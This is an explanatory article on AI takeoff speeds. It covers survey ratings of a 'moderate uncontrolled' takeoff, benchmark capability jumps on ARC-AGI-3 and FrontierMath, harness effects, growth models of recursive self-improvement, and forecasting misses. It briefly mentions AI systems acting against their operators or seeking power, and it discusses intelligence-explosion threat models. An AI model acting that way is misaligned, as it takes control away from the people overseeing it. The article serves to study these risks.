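# Moderate, continuous, uncontrolled AI takeoff: fast progress without a sharp break, and why society struggles to manage it

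## What is a moderate, uncontrolled AI takeoff?

A moderate, uncontrolled AI takeoff is a scenario in which artificial intelligence becomes far more capable over many months to several years, without a sudden leap, while nobody plans or regulates the pace. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) named this scenario in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI researchers and risk analysts to rate it alongside a slower takeoff, a much faster one, and one that governments and companies see coming and compete for.

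"Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which it begins to transform the economy. The term describes how long that period lasts and how progress unfolds during it, while estimates of when it starts are called "timelines". The two are separate, so one person can expect human-level AI in 2060 and vastly superhuman AI a week later, while another expects human-level AI next year and then thirty years of gradual improvement.

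The scenario's name combines claims about duration, continuity and control, each of which can be true without the others. A change that lasts five years may follow a steady curve or depart from it abruptly halfway through, and either may happen with or without a plan. People debating AI often conflate these claims, partly because writers have used "slow" to mean several different things.

### How long it lasts

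The best-known division by duration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His question, as the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, was how fast a human-level AI might become superintelligent, which means far more capable than people in practically every field. Kokotajlo, in a historical study for the research group AI Impacts, lists Bostrom's answers: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. (Weeks fall between the last two.)

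The length of a takeoff limits what anyone can do in response. A legislature can pass a law, see it fail and pass a better one if the takeoff lasts decades, but it can do nothing if the takeoff lasts days. A takeoff of two or three years leaves time to notice what is happening and perhaps to pass one law, but little time to find out whether the law worked.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted takeoffs lasting days, weeks or months as fast and those lasting years or decades as slow, with no middle category. They would therefore call an eight-month takeoff fast and a six-year takeoff slow, whereas Bostrom would call both moderate.

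Even people who agree on the labels and picture the same events can quote quite different takeoff lengths, because they start and stop the clock at different points. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, started it when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and stopped it when AI could do all of them. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI about as capable and general as a person) arrives by 2100, he gave about a 10% chance to a takeoff of under three months, 25% to under a year, 50% to under three years and 80% to under ten. When he instead timed AI research alone, from 20% of that work automated to 100%, his chance of a takeoff of under a year fell from 25% to 10%, and of under three years from 50% to 30%. He gave lower odds of a fast takeoff by this measure because he expects AI to automate AI research before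 the wider economy, so AI is already speeding up its own development by the time the economy-wide clock starts. His odds are a few years old and deserve little weight as a forecast now.

### Christiano's economic test

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff by the growth of the world economy, which avoids having to decide when a machine counts as "human-level". He proposed to call a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. The same should hold for other pairs, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. He reasoned that somewhat weaker AI systems would come before the extremely powerful ones and would already be useful enough to speed up growth.

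The doubling times in the test can be converted to compound yearly growth rates. If output doubles in four years, yearly growth *g* satisfies (1 + *g*)⁴ = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 19%. If output doubles in one year, growth is 100%.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
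| 1 year | 100% |

So Christiano's "slow" takeoff contains a stretch of four years in which the whole world economy grows about six times as fast as it does today, and that is only the lead-up to something faster. A made-up example shows how much speed the word can hold. Suppose growth doubles every year, from 3% to 6, 12, 24, 48 and then 100%. In the four years before the last one, output multiplies by 1.06 × 1.12 × 1.24 × 1.48, which is about 2.2. It has more than doubled, so the takeoff counts as slow, although the world has gone from ordinary growth to a yearly doubling in five years. (This path fails the eight-and-two version of the test, because output rises by less than half in the eight years before the first two-year doubling begins. Christiano's pairs do not always agree with each other.)

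Kokotajlo asked whether growth has ever been faster than "slow" in this sense, meaning that world output doubled in some number of years without having already doubled in four times as many. There are two apparent cases. Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, with no sign of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. It doubled again between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. Estimates for such distant times are rough, and Kokotajlo treats the older case as less certain. But if the figures are even approximately right, every later acceleration, including the Industrial Revolution, passed Christiano's test, and a takeoff that failed it would be the first to do so in about 5,000 years.

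A weakness of the test is that output may be a poor measure of technology. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. While the AI part is small, even very rapid growth in it barely changes the total. Suppose the rest of the economy stays at 99 units while the AI part grows tenfold every year. When the AI part reaches about 12 units, total output is about 111. A year later it is about 223, the first one-year doubling. In the four years before that doubling began, total output had risen by only roughly an eighth. Christiano's test would therefore not count this takeoff as slow, although the technology stayed on its trend throughout.

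### Smooth is not the same as slow

Because Christiano expected AI progress to be both gradual and spread over time, "slow takeoff" became a common name for smooth progress, however long it takes. The forum essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* rightly objects to this usage, because a smooth takeoff might take less calendar time than one that begins with a sudden break. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the point with the face of Mount Everest. The face is continuous, since any point on it is at nearly the same height as the point a millimetre away, but it is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

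Continuous progress, then, is progress that roughly follows its earlier trend, however steep that trend is. A discontinuity is a sudden gain worth many years of progress at the previous rate. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, used a similar definition, a very large and very sudden jump beyond what the previous trend would have led one to expect, and kept it apart from an intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which speeds up the research again, until years of advances fit into months or less. That process can start from an unbroken trend. The project also treated economic growth after the arrival of human-level machines as a further question, and it summarised the public positions of three well-known participants in the debate, with an unnamed sceptic for comparison:

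| | Intelligence explosion? | Discontinuity? | World economy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Growth keeps accelerating, with no significant doublings on the way |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | No | Growth keeps accelerating, with complete doublings of about a year on the way |
| Robin Hanson | No | No | Doubles every few weeks to months |
| Sceptic | No | No | Doubles over years or longer |

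Expecting AI progress to be continuous implies little about how fast it will be. Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that AI will eventually drive its own improvement at enormous speed. They disagree about whether this will start with a sudden break, as Yudkowsky has long argued. Hanson, an economist, expects neither an explosion nor a break, but he still forecasts an economy that doubles within months.

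Continuous progress can still be surprising. A capability jump is a large, quick rise in what AI systems can visibly do, and such jumps can happen while the underlying trend stays smooth. Steep growth can also catch people off guard. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, illustrates a fast takeoff in its textbook by asking readers to imagine the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two successive language models from OpenAI, happening every day. Growth in such a case is faster than exponential, so instead of doubling at fixed intervals, ability doubles in a month, then in a week, then in a day. The curve is still continuous, but someone who checked it every quarter would see only large jumps.

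### What "uncontrolled" adds

Kilian and colleagues offered their respondents four kinds of transition.

In the slow transition, AI develops incrementally over decades or longer, perhaps with an "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapse. In the moderate uncontrolled transition, AI develops rapidly, over months or years but in less than a decade, with no sharp discontinuity. The changes spread faster than people anticipated, with "surprising capability jumps that are extremely difficult for society to manage or understand". The moderate competitive transition is equally long, also lacks a sharp break, and also brings unexpected jumps. But governments and companies anticipate radical change and pursue it for advantage, possibly in the lead-up to a conflict, and they plan efforts at control. In the fast transition, a system at about human level improves itself into superintelligence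 within minutes, hours or days.

The scheme ties duration to continuity more tightly than necessary. It labels the fast condition "discontinuous" and both moderate conditions "continuous", so respondents could not rate a steep but continuous rise over a few weeks, or a five-year takeoff with one large jump in the middle. The fast condition is fast because of rapid self-improvement, which the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project would classify as an intelligence explosion, not a discontinuity.

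Kilian and colleagues define "uncontrolled" only by contrast with the competitive case. The contrast is clearer in *Definitions for Conditions*, a separate sheet of definitions for the survey that looks like an earlier draft. It labels one moderate takeoff "uncontrolled/continuous" and the other "controlled/competitive", and cites Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" as a model for the uncontrolled case. "Uncontrolled" refers to the technology's development and its spread through society. Nobody has planned the pace, and institutions cannot adjust in time.

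An uncontrolled takeoff could happen even if every AI system did exactly as its operator asked. The term is easy to confuse with "loss of control", which in AI safety usually means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it. Kilian and colleagues also discuss that danger at length, but in a separate part of the survey on technical safety risks, where respondents rated the chance that AI systems would come to seek power or influence. An uncontrolled takeoff might make misbehaving systems more likely, since hurried developers test less, but that claim needs separate evidence.

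Surprise is also part of the definition. The paper's discussion of its results describes the uncontrolled takeoff as an unexpected rapid increase in capabilities, and the competitive one as a case in which people anticipate rapid change. This complicates the definition, because people can foresee a change without being able to control it. They may see it coming for years and still fail to agree on who should slow it down.

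### How the survey rated it

To find respondents, Kilian and colleagues approached universities and research groups with programmes on AI risk, AI companies with safety teams, organisations that study threats to human survival, machine-learning researchers, and analysts of emerging technology in defence and intelligence. They also recruited through conferences and online forums on AI alignment. Some respondents came from leading AI companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI, while others described their own knowledge of the subject as basic.

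The questionnaire covered 47 conditions in 14 groups, of which the type of transition was one. For each condition respondents judged how likely it was and, separately, how much impact it would have on society and security if it came about. The authors received 79 completed surveys on likelihood and only 42 on impact, and they suspect that many technical people disliked the speculation that the impact questions called for. These are the average ratings for the four transitions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

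| Transition | Duration in the survey | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate uncontrolled | Months or years, less than a decade | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Moderate competitive | Many months to years, less than a decade | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Fast | Minutes, hours, days | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Slow | Decades or longer | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The two moderate takeoffs tied as the most likely, and the fast takeoff stood out as having the most impact. Respondents seem to have taken "impact" to mean something close to disruption, because they gave international cooperation on AI only 0.13. If so, they thought a moderate takeoff would be somewhat worse if nobody had planned for it (0.60) than if people had (0.50). But that difference is only a tenth of the scale and comes from 42 people, many of whom were guessing, so it is weak evidence.

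The likelihood figures are also not probabilities of rival outcomes, although the paper sometimes writes them as percentages. The four figures add up to 1.88, whereas the probabilities of four outcomes would add up to 1 if exactly one of them had to happen. Respondents were told to evaluate every condition independently, and some participants had raised concerns that the conditions overlapped. The ratings for when advanced AI will arrive were 0.42 for under 20 years, 0.66 for 20 to 40 years and 0.43 for over 40 years, which add up to 1.51 even though the periods barely overlap. Dividing each transition's rating by 1.88 would give a 29% chance of a moderate uncontrolled takeoff, but no respondent gave that number or anything that implies it. The ratings support a rough ordering. In 2022 this group found a takeoff of months to years more plausible than one of days, and both more plausible than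 one of decades.

Even the ordering warrants some caution. According to the paper, respondents with only basic knowledge gave erratic answers, while those with more experience stayed closer to the average. Recruitment favoured people who already took AI risk seriously, and they may well expect faster change than other computer scientists do. All the respondents answered when the striking recent advances were systems such as PaLM, a Google language model that could explain its reasoning, and DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that made pictures from written descriptions.

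The study then used the ratings to construct four stories about the future. It averaged the scores of 1,120 pairs of conditions and used a clustering algorithm to sort the results into four groups. The paper first lists the second story as an accelerated, uncontrolled, moderate transition. A page later, under the title "Accelerating Change", it describes the same story as a moderate competitive transition, in which blocs of nations compete for dominance and technology companies consolidate their power. The change may be an editing slip. The algorithm sorted conditions by their scores, and the two moderate takeoffs have the same likelihood score and nearly the same impact score, so it had little basis for distinguishing them.

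The story doesn't settle the matter, because it fits parts of both definitions. It has the rivalry of a competitive takeoff, and its safety standards and governance are in fairly good order. But its central danger is technology that accelerates faster than institutions or individuals can collectively manage, which is almost word for word the definition of an uncontrolled takeoff. Companies may see the change coming, race towards it and write careful safety plans for their own systems, but the overall pace can still be one that nobody chose.

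## How can steady progress produce sudden jumps in ability?

AI systems can improve steadily while their visible achievements change abruptly, because people mostly see test scores, finished tasks and new products. In March 2026 the best AI system scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. Yet over those six months a broad index of AI ability rose at nearly the same pace as before.

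Steady progress can produce sudden jumps through several mechanisms. Some only distort measurements of ability, while others change what people can do with AI from one week to the next.

### All-or-nothing tasks

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰. A model that is 90% reliable per step succeeds about 0.5% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable succeeds about 60% of the time. Someone who tried both on this task would call the first useless and the second a breakthrough, although reliability per step rose by only nine percentage points.

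The table shows what happens if the error rate keeps halving.

| Errors per 100 steps | Success on the 50-step task | Longest task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 5 | 8% | 14 steps |
| 2.5 | 28% | 27 steps |
| 1.25 | 53% | 55 steps |
| 0.6 | 73% | 111 steps |

If each halving takes six months, success on the task climbs from 8% to 53% in one year, after a long period near zero. Over the same year, the figure in the right-hand column doubles every six months. That figure is similar to the time horizon, which the testing organisation METR measures in hours of skilled human work. The formula exaggerates the effect for real systems, because they can sometimes notice and undo their mistakes.

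The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ARC-AGI-3 scores each level by dividing the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result, with a maximum of 100%. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the human scores 1%, and one that takes twice as many scores 25%, so using a fifth of the actions multiplies the score by 25.

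### The last weak step

Abilities rarely improve evenly. Suppose a model attempting the same 50-step task performs 48 steps with 99.9% reliability but the other two with only 2%. It completes the task just 0.04% of the time. If its developers raise one of the weak steps to 95%, it still succeeds less than 2% of the time. The same improvement to the other weak step raises the success rate to 86%, which makes the model useful.

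*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* calls an extreme version of this "missing gears" and gives the example of whole brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in software. Getting 99% of the way to an emulation would presumably yield far less than 99% of the abilities. Anyone who wants to use the system would therefore see a sudden jump in ability, even if the research that led to it was gradual.

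Something similar may have happened on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on games the systems could solve. Instead, it found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as a human once they work out a game's rules, so their main weakness seems to have been working out the rules.

### Infrequent releases

An ability that doubles every four months grows by 19% a month and eightfold in a year, so its progress seems gradual to someone who uses AI every week and sudden to someone who tries it once a year.

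The public sees AI progress mainly through model releases, so gradual improvement can look like a jump, even though the developer may have been using the new model internally for some time. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July 2026 post on Alberto's newsletter, compares two OpenAI models released three months apart. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. A release can also deliver gains from several lines of research at once. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes it as the product of years of research on initial training, on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and on making models follow human intentions.

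### Better tools around the same model

A model works inside a program, often called a harness, that passes it information, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. Changing the harness can transform the results without further training.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an unusually clear example. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize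 also found a large gain in its own tests of Astra, which scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory features.

Those two scores come from the same model on the same date, so the difference between them is not progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW also noticed that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features even with reasoning effort set to "none".

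The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, who considers it fair to test models with general settings that are open to every customer, but not with harnesses built for the benchmark. A specialised harness may not help with anything else. In one early test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

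General improvements can spread quickly. A new model takes months to train, but a better way of using an existing model can reach millions of people as soon as someone publishes it.

### Two benchmarks and a broad index

This table lists the successive record scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. The last column divides each score by its distance from 100%, which roughly corrects for test scores bunching up near the bottom and the top.

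| Model | Score | Score ÷ distance from 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026 launch) | 0.50% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 (24 July) | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | 62.7% | 1.7 |

The middle column looks like a long flat stretch followed by a leap. In the last column, every new record is three to six times the one before, so Astra's step was not unusual. This comparison is only a rough check, because ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency as well as success. The rise was still fast, since the last two records came only six weeks apart.

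The test conditions also changed a little. The best score at launch was initially 0.37%, but ARC Prize's revised paper from April put it at 0.50%. The human standard at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's September report instead compares Astra with the median player who finished each level.

Developers also knew by then what the ARC-AGI-3 games looked like, which is a bigger complication. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles, though it has no evidence that the company did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 beat its predecessor by much less, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore reflect skill at one kind of puzzle.

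Scores rose just as steeply on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The technology outlet QbitAI reported that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported scores of about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

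The early and late figures come from different problem sets. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the original tier of 50 problems with a corrected version of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems can hold scores down, because a correct answer may count as wrong. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% overall would have solved only about 9% of the sound ones, so the corrections explain very little of the rise to 97.6%.

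The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has by contrast risen fairly steadily. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* gives 150.0 for the best model in August 2025 and 158.6 for the best in March 2026, and Epoch later put Astra at 167. The index gained about eight and a half points in the seven months before the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and about as many in the six months after it. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change", which is fair for its own test, but a sudden leap across most abilities should have shown up in the index, and none did. Combining benchmarks smooths out jumps in individual ones, so the index can't rule out large jumps in particular skills.

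### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers were arguing about such jumps before either benchmark existed. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" of language models, which small models lack and large ones have, and which nobody could predict by extending the small models' results. On many tasks, performance stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply.

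Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of score had created most of these jumps. Most of the apparent cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, came from tasks scored by either multiple-choice accuracy or exact match, which gives no credit for an answer with even one wrong character. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, by counting how many characters needed changing or by measuring the probability a model assigned to the right option, the curves became smoother. Ruan and colleagues added in 2024 that early studies had tested very few model sizes, and that even a smooth curve can look like a step when only five points cover an enormous range of computing power. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reviews the dispute.

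The reply is right about the measurements, but the practical problem remains. As Shah and colleagues point out, people usually care about the all-or-nothing result, since a program that is almost correct may still not run. Researchers also tend to find the smooth measure only after the jump, when they know what to look for. Schaeffer's work shows that the ability was growing all along, but not that anyone could have predicted when it would become useful.

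Most reported jumps in ability were smaller than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues found only a few in which a model went from chance to above 90%, including GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a task designed to mislead language models. In both cases, developers had used roughly ten times as much computing power as for the previous model, or more.

### How often past technologies jumped

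Technologies sometimes make real jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that AI Impacts searched 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier path, and five more that put one ahead by between ten and a hundred years. Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

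About a third of the trends had at least one of the century-sized jumps. That share overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers chose trends where they suspected them. On average, a trend had one every thousand years.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is an example of a smooth trend producing a jump. Alcock and Brown crossed about four times faster than the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Once they could, years of improvement in speed showed up in the record all at once. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, which Grace notes could have been predicted by someone who followed the separate trends.

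The size of a jump sometimes depends on the expected growth curve. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But warships of the period were growing faster than exponentially, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Similarly, during an intelligence explosion, an AI system that looks decades early on an exponential curve may be on schedule on a steeper one.

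Grace also found that jumps were much more common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures (4.6 per trend against 0.7, counting the less certain ones). This fits the difference between single benchmarks and the broad index. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no large jumps. However, 15 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump may be the start of a faster trend.

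### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan, which Shah and colleagues set out in 2025, relies on an assumption they call approximate continuity, that general AI abilities will grow fairly smoothly with the computing power, data and research effort put into AI development. They make no assumption about how fast abilities will grow in calendar time.

Suppose that every tenfold increase in research effort brings the same gain in ability. If human researchers need five years to multiply their effort by ten, the gain takes five years. If automated researchers need three months, it takes three months. A graph of ability against effort is the same in both cases, but a graph of ability against time rises much more steeply in the second. Shah and colleagues think there is a significant chance of a large jump in ability with respect to time if AI becomes as good as experts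 at AI research.

Researchers want to assume that progress is continuous because they can then test safety measures on each generation of models and prepare only for the next few. They can tolerate some jumps, as long as a model does not go from incapable to reliable in one step, surprises are rare enough to deal with, and a leap in one skill leaves other weaknesses that limit what the model can do.

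Their evidence for continuity comes partly from history, including Grace's study, and partly from AI itself. One analysis they cite predicted overall benchmark results across a tenfold increase in computing power, but with errors of up to 20 percentage points, which can be the difference between a frustrating tool and a useful one. Another predicted average performance to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power.

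Shah and colleagues also argue that a large field divides its work into many smaller problems, so solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. This is convincing while many bottlenecks remain. When only one is left, as in the example with two weak steps, the same argument implies that solving it produces a jump. They reply that other technologies have such thresholds too, and jumps are still rare there.

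Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness rose by 55 points, a larger rise than in most of the cases Shah and colleagues had reviewed, but the score was still too low to call reliable. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 both went from very low to high within 15 months, so the "not too frequent" part of the assumption looks weaker than it did in 2025. The "not too general" part has held up best, given the steady index.

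None of this strictly tests the assumption, which relates ability to inputs. Outsiders rarely know how much computing power and research effort went into a new model, so they can't tell whether a surprising result came from a break in the trend or from a much bigger investment.

Shah and colleagues recognise that the plan also has a gap. Better tools may produce larger jumps in ability than bigger models do, and a technique discovered by outsiders could suddenly give every user of an existing model abilities that nobody has tested for safety. They respond to the problem of rapid acceleration by arguing that AI systems would also do much of the safety work, giving the people in charge more help as progress sped up. That could work inside a company with trustworthy AI systems, but it does little for people outside whose work still takes as long as it did before.

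### What forecasters missed

Many forecasters have failed to foresee AI progress, though it should be predictable if it is as steady as the index suggests. In late 2025, a panel of AI experts predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

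That looks like five years of progress in a few weeks because the set had only 15 problems. According to a comment below the Institute's article, the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts had in effect predicted two correct answers for 2026 and five for 2030, so only three problems separated the two forecasts.

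A second miss is harder to explain by the small size of a test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked for predictions of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete 80% of the time. For the end of 2026, the median answers of experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours. METR's measurements had nearly reached that level in May, around the time of the survey. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030. Going from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, so the forecast implies that each doubling takes about three years, while recent doublings have taken months.

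People who extended the existing curves did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
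| FrontierMath (all but the hardest tier) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were nearly right about two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They were furthest off on revenue, where even those who expected very fast progress guessed about half the true figure. Epoch AI found that some of those who guessed too low on Cybench had judged by how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend.

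Forecasters can extrapolate a trend only once it is visible. In March, ARC-AGI-3 scores showed no trend, and a score of 0.50% could have meant that success was two releases or ten years away. In July, when GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, Alberto remarked that if the trend continued, scores would reach the benchmark's ceiling by the end of the year. Astra was most of the way there by September.

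## What determines how fast AI improves?

AI progress depends on computing power, algorithms, data and the work of researchers. Until recently people did nearly all of the research, so progress depended on how fast companies could buy chips and hire staff. But as AI systems take over the research, better AI does more and better research, which in turn improves AI. Much of the disagreement over whether takeoff will last months or decades is about how strong this feedback loop is.

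### The four inputs

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast each input to AI progress grows. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Very little is public about spending on data.

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computing power. Matching GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, took about 700 times less training in 2026 than in 2019. A common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but one that counts every kind of improvement puts the annual gain at tenfold.

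Researchers call the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute". If training runs use four to five times as much computing power each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power on the final training runs for its products, and most of the rest on experiments.

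AI can raise several of these inputs. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, and AI can also help design the chips. But new chips need factories and data centres, which take years to build, whereas a company can use better software in its own research almost immediately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on software, and most models of a rapid takeoff hold the number of chips fixed.

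### The feedback loop as a growth model

Economists who model the loop usually adapt an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Write *A* for the efficiency of AI software and *L* for research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the pace at which the same researchers make further gains.

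While people do the research, the size of the workforce, *L*, depends on hiring. Once AI does all the research, *L* grows in proportion to software efficiency, *A*, because software that needs half the computing power lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because the workforce doubles, and divides it by 2^β because the remaining ideas are harder. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means that the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, are above 1.

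The table sets β at 1 and assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months.

| *r* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 10 months | 29 months | 11 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | just under 4 years |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 11 days | 17 months |

If *r* is below 1, progress slows but does not stop. If *r* is exactly 1, progress does not accelerate, but software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in under four years.

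Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that if *A* measures efficiency, the equation describes AI researchers becoming more numerous, not more intelligent. Chan and colleagues get around this limitation by assuming that gains in ability are equivalent to a proportional number of extra researchers, which they admit is questionable. The assumption could be too cautious, since many mediocre researchers may never produce what one brilliant researcher does.

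### Estimates of *r*

Diminishing returns are the first obstacle to an explosion. Chan and colleagues note that chip design, crop science and drug development have needed ever larger research teams to maintain their earlier pace of improvement. The exponent β captures these diminishing returns, so an estimate of *r* already accounts for them.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared the growth in software efficiency with the growth in research effort, which they measured by counting published papers. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models runs from just above 1 to 3.2, while the intervals for the other two subfields start at 0.73 and 0.38.

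Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. It leaves out ideas that language-model researchers borrow from other fields, for example, and it doesn't measure the computing power used for each paper. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers. If software efficiency triples each year, their figures give an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

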